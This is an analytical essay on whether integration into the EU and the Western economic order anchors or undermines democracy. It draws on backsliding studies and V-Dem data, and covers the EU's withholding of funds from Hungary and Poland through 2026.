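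In *The International Liberal Foundations of Democratic Backsliding*, Hafner-Burton and Schneider (2023) look beyond the EU and argue that integration into the Western economic order gives an elected leader with autocratic ambitions "political cover". Western governments expect integration to produce stable democracy eventually, so they judge early violations leniently and avoid punishing a country that seems to want to belong. They may even send more help, hoping to strengthen moderates. The leader proceeds in small legal steps, none of which looks serious enough to justify a confrontation.

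Such a leader also gains more directly, by using money from trade, investment and aid to reward allies and by blaming foreign institutions when policy goes wrong. Hungary's government did both, and the prime minister could campaign against Brussels while still receiving EU money. According to figures that Hafner-Burton and Schneider cite, EU spending equalled about 3.4 per cent of national income between 2014 and 2020 and financed nearly all public investment, and contracts went to businesses close to the prime minister.

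Their statistical test covers 97 democracies from 1992 to 2021. They define backsliding more strictly than Meyerrose does, as a sustained decline totalling at least 0.10 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index. They measure integration mainly by an index of openness to trade and finance. A one-standard-deviation increase in that index more than doubles the odds of backsliding, about the same as the effect of political polarisation. If a country's chance of backsliding were 5 per cent, doubling the odds would raise it to about 9.5 per cent.

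The association is significant only when the governing parties show some hostility to pluralism, for example by denying that their opponents are legitimate. Populism without that hostility made no difference. The association also weakens where parliaments, courts and civil society can hold the government to account. This is consistent with the gender equality study, in which the effect of a tie to outsiders also depended on domestic institutions.

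The two accounts partly disagree. Meyerrose thinks integration does harm partly by leaving governments too little freedom over policy, whereas Hafner-Burton and Schneider stress the resources and freedom it gives a leader who wants to abuse them. She also expects long democratic experience to protect a country, at least for a time, but they find the association even among countries with such experience. Their statistics do not directly measure political cover, which they trace only in Hungary, a case they chose because it fits the pattern.

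### Do shaky democracies join more?

The best reason to doubt these results is Moravcsik's argument that threatened new democracies are the most eager to bind themselves. If he is right, countries with many binding memberships would get into trouble more often than others even if membership helped them, just as people in hospital are sicker than people outside it.

Meyerrose considers two versions of the problem. A country might improve its institutions to gain admission and slip back afterwards, or a struggling democracy might join for protection and continue to struggle. She therefore controls for the level of democracy at the start of each five-year period and its change over the previous five years. She also controls for income, polarisation and regional conditions, among other things, and allows for lasting differences between countries and regions.

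These steps deal fairly well with candidates that slip back, but less well with governments that join out of fear. A government may join an organisation because it knows that an extremist party is growing, well before any expert lowers the country's score. Her method of allowing for lasting differences between countries, random effects, also assumes that these differences are unrelated to how many organisations a country joins, which is the point in dispute. She prefers it because she has few observations per country, so the usual alternative would give imprecise estimates.

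Hafner-Burton and Schneider do use that alternative, fixed effects, which in essence compares each country with itself at other times. They also use an instrumental variable, which influences integration but should affect backsliding only through integration. They check whether integration first brings hostile parties to power, and whether the strategic interests of the United States, China or Russia explain the pattern. As a placebo test, they check whether integration also predicts moves towards democracy. It does not, which makes it less likely that integrated countries are simply more prone to change in either direction. Their main result holds in all these tests.

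The association is therefore hard to dismiss, but neither project shows what would have happened to the same countries outside these organisations. Fixed effects cannot account for a threat that grows over time, and the reliability of an instrumental-variable estimate depends on the assumption behind the instrument. Both projects also rely on expert ratings, and Hafner-Burton and Schneider acknowledge research suggesting that such ratings may exaggerate the worldwide decline of democracy. Their main index measures how open an economy is. Their finding bears on external anchors only indirectly, because a country can trade a great deal without committing to keep its courts independent.

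### Binding later majorities

Some people object to external anchors even when they work. A government elected by 51 per cent of voters might sign a treaty that fixes a policy, and ten years later 60 per cent might want a different one. They could vote for the change, but it would do their country serious harm. Meyerrose argues that handing decisions on the economy and immigration to the EU has weakened representation in member countries, and that this loss of sovereignty was "foundational" to Britain's departure.

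Defenders reply that elected governments agreed to these terms. Hungarian and Polish voters approved accession in referendums in 2003. Every generation inherits debts and treaties it did not choose, and a state that finds the terms intolerable can leave, as Britain did.

This is a good answer to anyone who calls such commitments illegitimate in principle. It is more awkward for those who value them as anchors, because they cannot argue both that a commitment is democratic because leaving is easy and that it works because leaving is hard. Voters also have to accept or reject membership as a whole, so a majority that dislikes one rule on state subsidies cannot drop that rule and stay in the single market. Consent is even weaker if the government that gave it did not expect to face the consequences, which Blake's findings on investment treaties suggest may happen.

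Whether an international commitment harms democracy depends largely on what it protects. An outside court that stops a government from closing newspapers or rigging an election preserves later majorities' ability to choose, while a treaty that fixes tariffs takes a choice away from them, even if the tariffs are sensible. Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik argue that international integration helps sustain liberal democracy, and their argument is most convincing for commitments that protect newspapers and elections. EU accession includes both kinds of commitment, and according to Meyerrose, the EU has put far more effort into enforcing detailed policies than into building democratic institutions.

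She would have the EU leave more decisions on taxes, spending and social policy to its members, as the international arrangements after the Second World War did, and give more support to parties, civil society groups and courts. She does not want countries to turn inward, and she accepts that returning control over monetary policy or the free movement of people to members would undermine the EU's core purposes. Her proposal would answer much of the democratic objection, but a government that wanted to protect an economic reform from its successors would often need an anchor other than the EU.

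## Whether reforms lasted after countries joined the European Union

Supporters of external anchors think outside commitments hold reforms in place, so most reforms should survive after a country joins the EU and membership is no longer a reward to be earned. Critics expect reforms to last in some countries and collapse in others, depending on who governs, because they think reforms need defenders at home. The evidence favoured the supporters in 2010 but is much more mixed now.

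### The first four years of membership

*Why No Backsliding?* (2010), by Levitz and Pop-Eleches, compared the new members with other post-communist countries, 28 countries in all, between 1990 and 2007. It used eight yearly ratings from the World Bank and from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties. The ratings covered elections and basic freedoms, political stability, the courts, the quality of government, the rule of law and corruption.

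The simple averages showed a mild decline. The World Bank's rating for control of corruption rose by 0.021 points a year while countries were candidates and fell by 0.020 a year after they joined. Government effectiveness went from a yearly gain of 0.036 to a yearly loss of 0.008. Political stability worsened most, perhaps because parties that had held together for the sake of accession no longer needed to. These changes are small on a scale of about five points, and the new members' governance record did not differ significantly from that of post-communist countries outside the EU.

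Levitz and Pop-Eleches then adjusted for each country's history, including its religion and whether it had been part of the Soviet Union, and for how far it had already reformed, since a country with a high score has less room to improve. After these adjustments, the new members were still improving faster than countries that had never been candidates. This was true of political and civil rights, elections, government effectiveness and, less certainly, corruption. On most measures, their lead was smaller than before accession. Reform had slowed but not reversed, which Levitz and Pop-Eleches call "coasting along".

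The evidence on political and civil rights is weaker than it looks. Almost every new member received a better Freedom House score in the year it joined, and Levitz and Pop-Eleches could find no reason for this other than accession itself. When they tried to correct for the EU's tendency to choose promising candidates, the apparent effect of conditionality on governance shrank considerably. They inferred that there may have been little backsliding because the EU had never pushed candidates far beyond what they would have done anyway. If that is right, the early record is poor evidence that membership anchors reforms, because the EU had prompted little reform that could be reversed.

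Levitz and Pop-Eleches pointed to aid, trade and contact with the West as influences that had replaced the prospect of membership. Countries that received more aid from the European Commission improved faster on democracy and government effectiveness, though not on corruption or the rule of law. Aid seemed to account for 20 to 25 per cent of the extra progress that countries made as candidates, and EU funds were due to grow after accession. Trade with the EU was associated with progress on democracy and corruption but explained almost none of the candidates' extra progress. Countries whose citizens travelled abroad more, or that had more emigrants in Western Europe, made faster progress against corruption.

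To find out why travel might matter, the two researchers commissioned a survey of 1,200 Bulgarians in July 2008. People who had worked or travelled in the West, or whose families had, were no more likely than others to think officials corrupt. But they were less satisfied with the government's efforts against corruption, and more likely to protest, strike or contact a politician. Kelemen's argument that emigration removes a government's critics may still hold for people who stay abroad, as opposed to those who return with higher expectations, although people abroad can still vote. An expert whom Levitz and Pop-Eleches interviewed said that about 80 per cent of Poles in Britain voted against the nationalist government of the Kaczyński brothers in the 2007 election, which it lost.

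The data end in 2007, so they cover four years of membership for the eight post-communist countries that joined in 2004 and only one year for Bulgaria and Romania. They do not cover the financial crisis, Orbán's return to office in Hungary in 2010 or the return to power of the Kaczyńskis' Law and Justice party in Poland in 2015. Levitz and Pop-Eleches limited their conclusion to the period before the crisis.

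### What later data added

Börzel and Schimmelfennig (2016), in *Coming Together or Drifting Apart?*, compared the same countries over time as the EU's offer changed from loose partnership through association and candidacy to membership. A credible prospect of membership was associated with an increase in the World Bank's governance ratings of about a fifth of the full sample's range, roughly the gap between Albania and Croatia in 2014. Weaker offers had no systematic effect.

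Countries were better governed after joining than they had been under the loosest partnership. But compared with all the earlier incentives combined, membership had a slightly negative effect, and this result was not robust. The EU had more influence on how effectively countries were governed than on how democratic they were. Estonia, Latvia, Romania and Slovakia started well behind on democracy and improved before accession, but only Estonia and Slovakia kept their progress afterwards. The regressions run only to 2012 because later income figures were missing, so they cover little of Hungary's decline and none of Poland's.

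*The democratic backsliding paradigm in enlarged European Union countries* (2023) used V-Dem's expert ratings to study 18 members and candidates from 2000 to 2020. Among the ten post-communist countries that joined in 2004 and 2007, it found clear backsliding only in Hungary and Poland. Bulgaria's score on V-Dem's electoral democracy index fell from about 0.70 in 2010 to 0.62 in 2020. Romania's score rose from 0.62 in 2005 to more than 0.75 in 2020, despite a setback in the late 2010s.

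By 2025 the list was longer. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* uses much the same threshold for decline as Hafner-Burton and Schneider, 0.1 on the electoral democracy index. It also keeps a watchlist of countries that have lost at least 0.075. The table shows every country that has joined the EU since 2004. The final column gives the last year before each decline began.

| Country | Joined | Regime in 2025 | Direction in 2025 |
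|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2004 | Electoral autocracy | Declining (2009) |
| Croatia | 2013 | Electoral democracy | Declining (2012) |
| Romania | 2007 | Electoral democracy | Declining (2020) |
| Slovakia | 2004 | Electoral democracy | Declining (2022) |
| Slovenia | 2004 | Electoral democracy | Declining (2022) |
| Poland | 2004 | Electoral democracy | Recovering |
| Bulgaria | 2007 | Electoral democracy | On the watchlist |
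| Cyprus | 2004 | Liberal democracy, borderline | On the watchlist |
| Malta | 2004 | Electoral democracy, borderline | No marked change |
| Lithuania | 2004 | Liberal democracy, borderline | No marked change |
| Czechia | 2004 | Liberal democracy | No marked change |
| Estonia | 2004 | Liberal democracy | No marked change |
| Latvia | 2004 | Liberal democracy | No marked change |

Democracy was declining in five of the thirteen countries and recovering in Poland after an earlier decline. Hungary's score on the liberal democracy index has fallen by 0.45 since 2009, the largest fall of any country now in decline, while Slovakia's has fallen by 0.19 since 2022. Hungary is the only one that V-Dem no longer classifies as a democracy.

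Slovakia shows that early judgements about whether reforms lasted can be wrong. Börzel and Schimmelfennig named it as one of the two countries that had kept their gains, and the 2023 study still counted it as stable. Its decline began about 18 years after it joined, while Romania's began just after its best year. V-Dem's reasons, quoted in IntelliNews' *Democratic decline deepens in Eastern Europe as global slide to autocracy accelerates*, include intimidation of the opposition and attacks on the media from 2021.

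The count also depends on V-Dem's rules. In a commentary printed with the report, four of the project's five principal investigators caution that the lines between regime types are arbitrary and that the start and end dates of declines are also arbitrary in many respects. When they compare 2015 with 2025 directly, they find large changes on both of V-Dem's main indices in Hungary and Slovenia, but on only one in Croatia, Romania and Slovakia. The BTI, a separate index from Germany's Bertelsmann Foundation, gives a slightly different list. Its *A Test of Resilience* names Bulgaria, Hungary and Slovakia as cases of political backsliding.

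Levitz and Pop-Eleches compared the new members with their neighbours, and a rough version of the same comparison is possible with the figures for 2025. V-Dem counts 24 countries in Eastern Europe, 11 of which belong to the EU. Democracy was declining in five of the 11 members (45 per cent) and six of the 13 non-members (46 per cent), so membership does not appear to have made decline rarer. Ten of the members were still democracies, compared with five of the non-members, but most of the members were already well ahead before they joined.

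### What Hungary and Poland dismantled

Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in the Hungarian parliament in April 2010, enough to change the constitution without opposition votes. By the end of the year, a new media council chosen by the Fidesz majority supervised the press and broadcasters, and the Constitutional Court had lost its power to review most budget and tax laws. Parliament passed a new constitution in 2011. A lower retirement age then forced out many senior judges. A new electoral law, first used in 2014, cut the number of seats and redrew the constituencies to the governing party's advantage.

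V-Dem's ratings fell in much the same order. Its ratings for freedom of expression and checks on the executive declined from 2010, and those for the fairness of elections from about 2014. Since 2018, V-Dem has classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds multiparty elections without the freedoms needed to make them fair. The 2023 study used a lower threshold for counting a country as a democracy, and Hungary still met it in 2020.

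In Poland, Law and Justice won a majority in October 2015 but too few seats to amend the constitution, so it worked through ordinary statutes and appointments. The president, whom the party had backed, refused to swear in judges the previous parliament had chosen for the Constitutional Tribunal, and the new majority elected its own. A law passed in late December let the government appoint the heads of public television and radio. In 2017 parliament took over choosing most members of the council that nominates judges, and the justice minister gained the power to replace the presidents of lower courts. The retirement age for Supreme Court judges fell in 2018.

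Poland's ratings for courts and media fell from 2015, but those for elections stayed high until 2020. In 2023 voters voted Law and Justice out of power. V-Dem has since recorded more independent high courts and less harassment of journalists, although Poland had not regained its rating as a liberal democracy by 2025.

Oddly, V-Dem's experts recorded a steeper fall in judicial constraints on the executive in Poland than in Hungary. The 2023 study suggests that they may have reacted to Poland's visible change in the law and given less weight to quieter interference with Hungarian judges. Expert ratings may therefore understate hollow compliance.

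Both governments left in place much of what accession had brought. Neither took away anyone's right to vote or stopped holding elections for office. Compliance with EU law generally held up across the region, as Sedelmeier had found. *Why the EU should work with opposition parties to avoid democratic backsliding* (Kartal 2020) found that control of corruption had generally deteriorated in the new members, but the protection of ethnic minorities had not.

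Kartal argues that candidacy strengthened parties that represent minorities, such as those of the Hungarians in Romania and the Turks in Bulgaria, and that these parties kept pressing for minority rights reforms after accession. Opposition parties had taken up the fight against corruption while the EU was popular, because its criticism of the government won them votes. They dropped the subject when the EU's popularity fell after accession. Kartal concludes that the EU can still influence members through opposition parties, but only while it is popular enough for voters to reward those parties.

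### Monitoring Bulgaria and Romania after they joined

Bulgaria and Romania joined in 2007 with the weakest governance ratings among the new members. Average income in the eight post-communist countries that had joined in 2004 was about 80 per cent higher than in Bulgaria and Romania. The EU doubted that the two countries were ready and kept monitoring them after they joined, through the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism. Gateva, in *Democracy promotion and safeguarding after accession*, notes that no other member has faced such monitoring.

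The Commission set four benchmarks for Romania and six for Bulgaria, mainly on the courts and corruption, and in Bulgaria also on organised crime. It published regular reports on each country, at first twice a year. The accession treaties added safeguard clauses that allowed the EU to freeze funds because of failures in governance. The Commission never invoked these clauses, and they expired after three years. After that, the Commission relied mostly on the reports to embarrass the two governments, although some other governments, notably the Dutch, cited the reports when refusing to let the two countries into the passport-free Schengen area.

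The EU had also reduced its leverage over Bulgaria before the monitoring began. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *When Did EU Anticorruption Conditionality Work, and When Did It Fail?* contrasts Bulgaria, which received a target date for accession before passing reforms, with Poland, which had to pass reforms first. In late 2006, EU experts still called Bulgaria's reforms "a total mess", but postponing accession had become too difficult politically. The article also claims that the EU never imposed meaningful sanctions on Bulgaria afterwards. This is a slight overstatement, because Bulgaria lost EU funds after a critical report in the summer of 2008, though that dispute was largely about its handling of EU money.

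Romania's government sacked its justice minister, Monica Macovei, in April 2007, three months after the country joined the EU. She had led an energetic campaign against corruption, and in 2006 the EU's justice commissioner had given her much of the credit for Romania's progress towards accession.

Levitz and Pop-Eleches examined the first years of monitoring in a second paper, *Monitoring, Money and Migrants* (2010). The rating for control of corruption fell by 0.09 points a year in Bulgaria and Romania between 2007 and 2009, compared with 0.02 in the eight earlier entrants after they joined. The rating for courts fell by 0.13 a year, compared with 0.01. Voice and accountability, a measure of political freedom, improved more in Bulgaria and Romania. Only this last difference was statistically significant, and the paper concluded that the two countries were not backsliding. But with two countries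 and about three years of data, even a serious decline might not have been statistically significant.

The longer record is no clearer. Under the same monitoring, Romania became more democratic up to 2020 while Bulgaria became less so. Romania's latest decline began before the Commission closed the mechanism in September 2023, so the end of monitoring cannot have started it. The mechanism may have helped people in Romania who already wanted cleaner courts, but it could not create that support where it was missing. It was also aimed at the countries the EU trusted least, but democracy declined most in Hungary, which had joined as a front-runner and was not monitored in this way.

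### Anti-corruption bodies and anti-corruption laws

The Global Anticorruption Blog argues that conditions worked best when they created an institution with its own staff and powers. Its example is Latvia, where the EU pressed for a Corruption Prevention and Combating Bureau. Some politicians resisted, and threats to its independence continued, but the bureau kept producing results after accession.

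Hungary relied on a broad anti-corruption law, the Glass Pockets Act, which it passed in 2003. After accession, the prime minister who had championed the law left office, and the body responsible for it shrank to a few civil servants in the justice ministry. Slovakia passed a law requiring the state to disclose its contracts with private firms, but business opposition prevented its full implementation. Slovakia also passed a law on party finance, but it came late and had loopholes. In these cases of hollow compliance, no particular person or body was responsible for objecting.

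An independent body has officials who will object, which raises the domestic cost of reversal, D in the inequality, but governments can still reverse reforms. Romania's anti-corruption prosecutors secured the conviction of a former prime minister in 2012, but in 2018 the justice minister forced the removal of their chief, Laura Codruța Kövesi. In 2024 Slovakia's government closed the Special Prosecutor's Office, which had handled serious corruption cases. Still, closing an office is public and happens on a known date, so outsiders and voters can react to it more easily than to a disclosure rule that goes unenforced. Latvia's success might be partly due to Latvian politics rather than the design of the bureau, since the comparison covers only a handful of countries that differ in other ways.

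### How much membership explains

The record partly supports the case for external anchors. A credible prospect of EU membership improved how countries were governed, and they kept most single-market rules after joining. But democratic checks survived in Estonia and Latvia and not in Hungary, although all three were under the same EU treaties, so the treaties alone cannot have decided the outcome.

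Domestic politics explains more. Fidesz had enough votes to remove Hungary's veto players, whereas Law and Justice had to leave Poland's constitution in place and lost power in elections that were still competitive. The 2023 study adds that the governments of Hungary and Poland, like those of Serbia and Turkey, attacked the media at about the same time as the other checks on the executive, leaving few people able to resist or even report what was happening.

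Serbia and Turkey also complicate the idea that backsliding begins after a country joins the EU, because both declined while still seeking membership. Serbia has fallen by 0.31 on the liberal democracy index since 2009. Supporters of the idea can answer that neither country had much reason to believe the EU would admit it, which fits Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's emphasis on credibility. But this answer narrows their claim considerably, since the prospect of membership would then protect democratic checks only while a country firmly expects to join and has not yet done so.

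Rates of decline were similar inside and outside the EU, which gives little support to the stronger claim that membership itself does harm. But this comparison is crude and could easily miss an effect as small as the one Meyerrose's figures imply. Kelemen's account of why backsliding persists fits Hungary better than Poland. In Hungary, the EU money that Levitz and Pop-Eleches expected to protect reforms kept going for years to the government that was dismantling them.

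## Whether withholding EU money restored the rule of law in Hungary and Poland

From 2021 the EU withheld money from the Hungarian and Polish governments. Voters later removed both, and the EU then released most of the money. The old governments made some narrow changes to get the money, and Hungary's new government probably changed its laws faster because of it. It is much less certain that losing the money also caused Orbán or Law and Justice to lose an election.

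### Why the early penalties failed

Under Article 7 of the EU treaty, four-fifths of the member governments can declare, with the European Parliament's consent, that a country is at clear risk of seriously breaching the EU's basic values. Ministers can suspend the country's rights, including its vote, by a qualified majority, but only after the leaders of all the other members agree that an actual breach exists.

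The Commission started the procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in September 2018. Each government promised to veto sanctions against the other, so neither had much to fear. The other governments held hearings but never voted even on the warning. *Enforcement, Incentives, and the Missing Link* (Marović and Barbullushi, 2026) concludes that the procedure did not change how Hungary's government behaved. In the inequality G > D + pL, the loss L would have been very large, but the probability p was close to zero.

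The Court of Justice can act without the governments' agreement, and it can fine a government for every day that it ignores an order. Its interventions sometimes worked. In October 2018 the Court ordered Poland to suspend its lower retirement age for Supreme Court judges, and within weeks parliament passed a law reinstating the judges. The Court was less successful in Hungary. It ruled against Hungary's lower retirement age for judges in November 2012, and the government changed the law, but by then other people held many of the senior posts. Few of the judges who had led courts got their old positions back.

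Other rulings came too late to help. The independent station Klubrádió lost its frequency in February 2021, and the Court found the refusal to renew its licence unlawful five years later. *Hungary* (Wahl, 2026) also records a ruling of 21 April 2026, nine days after Orbán lost the election, on a 2021 law that restricted how schools and media could portray homosexuality and transgender people to minors. For the first time, the Court held that a member state had breached the values in Article 2 of the EU treaty. The Commission can use the ruling against other governments, but only for breaches that are "manifest and particularly serious". SIEPS's *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU* (2026) defends this threshold because it preserves national sovereignty.

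The fines were also small. In October 2021 the Court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended its Disciplinary Chamber, a body that could punish judges for their rulings. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the fines from the country's EU funds. A year of fines came to €365 million, less than 0.1 per cent of Poland's national income. At the time, the EU was also holding up a Polish recovery plan worth €35.4 billion, about 97 times that amount.

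### Making EU money depend on the rule of law

Regulation 2020/2092, usually called the Conditionality Regulation, has applied since January 2021. To use it, the EU must find that breaches of the rule of law damage its budget or financial interests, or seriously risk doing so, in a sufficiently direct way. For example, the regulation covers a case in which prosecutors refuse to investigate a minister's friend who overcharges for an EU-funded road, because EU money is at stake. Closing a newspaper might do more harm to democracy but would not usually meet the test.

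The Commission proposes a penalty and the Council, where national ministers sit, decides by qualified majority. This requires the support of at least 55 per cent of governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, so a single ally can no longer protect a government from a penalty. The Council can suspend payments or commitments for future spending, and it can forbid new EU contracts with particular bodies. The penalised government must still pay people and organisations what it already owes them under EU programmes.

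Hungary and Poland challenged the regulation in court. EU leaders had agreed in December 2020 that the Commission would wait for the judgment before using it. In February 2022 the Court upheld the regulation, reasoning that it protects the budget and does not duplicate Article 7. The Commission announced its first use of the regulation in April 2022, two days after Orbán won another two-thirds majority, so the delay spared him a penalty during the campaign.

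The EU withheld money in two other ways. Its post-pandemic recovery fund pays governments when they meet agreed milestones. Hungary had to meet 27 "super milestones", most of them on courts and corruption, before it could receive any regular payment. The general rules for cohesion funds, which mainly support poorer regions, let the Commission refuse to reimburse projects while a country fails to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. European Law Blog's *Who Bears the Costs of Systemic Rule of Law Breaches?* puts the total frozen in Hungary by all these means at more than €30 billion.

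The first judgments on a penalty under the Conditionality Regulation came on 30 September 2026 and concerned Hungarian universities. In 2021 Orbán's government had moved many public universities into trusts and given politicians close to it indefinite seats on the trusts' boards. The Council responded by banning new EU contracts with the trusts and the institutions they ran. The ban cut 21 universities, with about 60 per cent of the country's students and staff, off from new funding under the Erasmus+ exchange programme and the Horizon Europe research programme.

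Six of the universities sued and lost in the General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice. The judges held that the EU could withhold the money without proving that the universities themselves had done anything wrong. But they reviewed the Council's decision in full and refused to defer to it merely because the subject was politically sensitive. European Law Blog observes that students were being harmed by their government's conduct, but that sparing them would have weakened the pressure on that government.

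### What Orbán's government did to get the money

In September 2022 the Commission proposed suspending €7.5 billion of Hungary's cohesion funds. The government promised remedies, including an Integrity Authority to detect fraud and conflicts of interest in EU spending. In December the Council judged these insufficient but reduced the suspension to about €6.3 billion. In the same week Hungary dropped its opposition to an €18 billion loan for Ukraine and a global minimum tax on companies.

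Hungary's parliament then changed the law on the courts in 2023 and gave more power to the National Judicial Council, a body elected by judges. According to Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023), the official gazette published a required law on 13 December, the government notified Brussels in the early afternoon, and the Commission confirmed shortly after 17:30 that Hungary could claim about €10.2 billion. The next day Orbán left the room while the other leaders agreed to open accession talks with Ukraine.

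Many members of the European Parliament suspected a trade, according to Daniel Freund's *EU Advocate General* (2026), published on the website of one of those members. The Parliament sued the Commission in March 2024. In February 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended annulling the release. In her view, the Commission may pay only when each reform it has demanded is in force and being applied, and it must explain its reasons. She found that it had allowed payment before some of the laws took effect and had not properly checked the changes concerning the supreme court. But she thought the Parliament had not shown that the Commission misused its powers, according to the Court's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026). Judges do not have to follow such opinions, and the case was still undecided in autumn 2026.

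Whatever the Court decides, the episode shows a limit to majority voting on penalties. The EU needed Hungary's consent for decisions on Ukraine, so punishing Orbán risked a Hungarian veto on them. A government that can block other EU decisions can trade its consent for leniency, even if it cannot veto the penalties themselves.

The government did little beyond what that payment required. A resolution of the European Parliament (2025) cites the Commission's finding that Hungary had made no progress on all but one of the previous year's key recommendations on the rule of law. Suspended commitments lapse after two years, so Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion at the end of 2024. Orbán evidently preferred losing the money to meeting the remaining conditions, which would have exposed contracts and allies to closer scrutiny.

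Marović and Barbullushi wrote before the election that money had changed governments' behaviour where monitoring alone had not. They also acknowledged that Hungary had often tailored its reforms narrowly to keep political control, and that financial pressure could slow decline without undoing what was already entrenched. Their evidence from Hungary supports this cautious view better than their summary's claim that financial conditions "consistently" work.

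### The settlement after April 2026

On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to change the constitution. By 29 May he and the Commission had agreed on terms for releasing €16.4 billion (€10 billion from the recovery fund and €6.4 billion in cohesion funds). Hungary had to complete its recovery milestones by 31 August. It told the Commission its old plan was no longer achievable and submitted a new one, and parliament amended more than 100 laws over the summer, according to Euronews' *Hungary says it has met all conditions* (2026).

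The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision amending the Implementing Decision of 15 December 2022* (2026) sets out the required reforms. The Integrity Authority should be able to intervene when other authorities fail to act against corruption. People should be able to ask a court to review a prosecutor's decision to drop certain corruption cases. The National Judicial Council's opinion should be binding on matters such as transferring judges and whether candidates are suitable to lead the supreme court. Public authorities should no longer be able to challenge final judgments in the Constitutional Court. The government also had to phase out the university trusts.

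Hungary also joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which Orbán had always refused to do. Membership is itself an external anchor, because prosecutors outside the control of Hungarian ministers can now investigate fraud against the EU budget. A later government could understaff a domestic watchdog more easily than it could stop the European office's investigations.

The new government also made changes that the EU had not asked for in the plan. A constitutional amendment of July 2026 restored the Constitutional Court's full jurisdiction, but it also ended the president's term at once. It brought back an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, ending four judges' terms on 1 September. Orbán had also used an age limit to remove judges. Magyar's supporters can reply that he was removing people whom a captured system had appointed, but another government with two-thirds of the seats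 could use the same method. The amendment also removed the two-thirds requirement for changing some laws, which will make them easier for future governments to repair or abuse.

On 9 September the government told the Commission that it had met the conditions set in 2022. The Commission agreed two weeks later, and the Council lifted the measures on 13 October. The table shows what had happened to the main sums by late November.

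| Money | Reason for withholding it | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| €6.3 billion, cohesion funds | Corruption and procurement, under the Conditionality Regulation | €4.2 billion released; about €2.1 billion lost or reallocated |
| €10.2 billion, cohesion funds | Judicial independence | Released in December 2023; court challenge undecided in the autumn |
| €2.2 billion, cohesion funds | Academic freedom and LGBTI rights | Still blocked |
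| €10 billion, recovery fund | Unmet milestones | Nearly all approved in a preliminary assessment, but not yet paid |

Portfolio's *Megszületett a várva várt döntés* (2026) is the source of the sums for the Conditionality Regulation. It also reports that the EU was still withholding some money over asylum rules and certain social conditions. It breaks the €10 billion down into about €6.5 billion in grants and €3.5 billion in loans, which Hungary will have to repay. The May agreement covered the €2.2 billion that remained blocked, but Hungary had not yet met the conditions for it.

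On 20 November the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of the 127 milestones and targets for the recovery money. Hungary had only partly delivered the other, an evaluation report on tax rules. According to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark*, a committee of national officials had until 18 December to give its opinion, and the Commission could still deduct a sum for the incomplete report. Таралеж's *Европейската комисия одобри отпускането на близо 10 млрд. евро за Унгария* reported that an official expected the deduction to be minimal and that payment was due by the end of the year. The universities could rejoin the exchange and research programmes in spring 2027.

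The Article 7 procedure was harder to end than the financial penalties. Magyar had hoped to close it by October or November. When ministers discussed it on 13 October, they neither ended it nor moved it towards sanctions. Michael McGrath, the Commissioner for the rule of law, said the European Parliament could withdraw its request or the Council could end its discussions, but the Commission could do neither.

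Some lawyers thought the EU was moving too fast. Soon after the election, John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele argued that it should release money only once the new laws were being applied. Gábor Spuller warned against checking only whether violations had stopped, and not whether courts and other institutions were becoming independent. According to Wahl, the Commission itself still criticised Hungary in July for its low rate of prosecutions and final judgments in high-level corruption cases. Two weeks in September were too short to find out whether prosecutors would charge a minister, though long enough to read the new laws.

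### Poland received its money before it repaired its courts

Morijn and Scheppele based their warning on Poland. In June 2022 the EU approved Poland's recovery plan on condition that the government change how it disciplined judges. The next month a new chamber of the Supreme Court replaced the Disciplinary Chamber, though critics considered it too similar to the old one. In early 2023 parliament passed another bill to satisfy the Commission, but President Andrzej Duda sent it to the Constitutional Tribunal, whose judges were quarrelling over who led them and could not agree to rule. The regular recovery payments were still frozen when Law and Justice lost its majority in October.

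Donald Tusk became prime minister in December 2023, and his justice minister presented a reform programme the following February. Within days the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion, including €76.5 billion in cohesion funds. The Commission ended the Article 7 procedure in May 2024. By then Poland had joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office and accepted the primacy of EU law, but had not passed most of the planned judicial laws.

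Tusk's government could not enact its bills to reform the Polish judiciary. A Polish president can veto a bill or send it to the Constitutional Tribunal, and overriding a veto takes three-fifths of the votes in the lower house, which Tusk's coalition does not have. In 2024 President Duda referred bills on the National Council of the Judiciary and on the Tribunal itself to the Tribunal, where judges chosen by Law and Justice held the majority. Roughly 3,000 judges have been appointed or promoted through the council since parliament began choosing most of its members, so the government must also decide what to do about them and their judgments.

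Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice supported, won the presidency in June 2025. That November he refused to promote 46 judges, and in February 2026 he vetoed another bill to change how the judicial council is chosen. Poland continued to receive EU money, and ABC Color's *Bruselas entrega 10.000 millones a Hungría en único pago al país* (2026) reported that the Commission listed a final recovery payment of €12.7 billion for Poland in November 2026.

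Critics can fairly say that the Commission gave up its leverage before the laws were in place, but holding the money longer would probably not have persuaded either president. Both were opponents of Tusk and would have had little to gain from helping him bring home €137 billion. Veto players can protect courts from a hostile government, but in this case they were keeping the damage to the courts in place. Further delay would mainly have hurt the ministers who wanted to repair the courts, and might have helped the party that had damaged the courts.

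### What would have happened without the penalties

Withholding money influenced the old governments only if they would have made fewer changes had the EU paid them anyway. For the narrow reforms, this is easy to believe. Orbán's government had spent a decade reducing the independence of judges, then gave their council more power when €10.2 billion depended on it. In Poland, Law and Justice abolished the Disciplinary Chamber during negotiations over its recovery plan, but it also faced daily fines, so the withheld money was not the only pressure. Neither government gave up control of the institutions that mattered most to it.

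The claim that losing EU money changed how Hungarians voted is harder to test. It depends on whether Orbán would have won, or at least lost less heavily, if the money had arrived on time but inflation, the scandals and the challenger had been the same.

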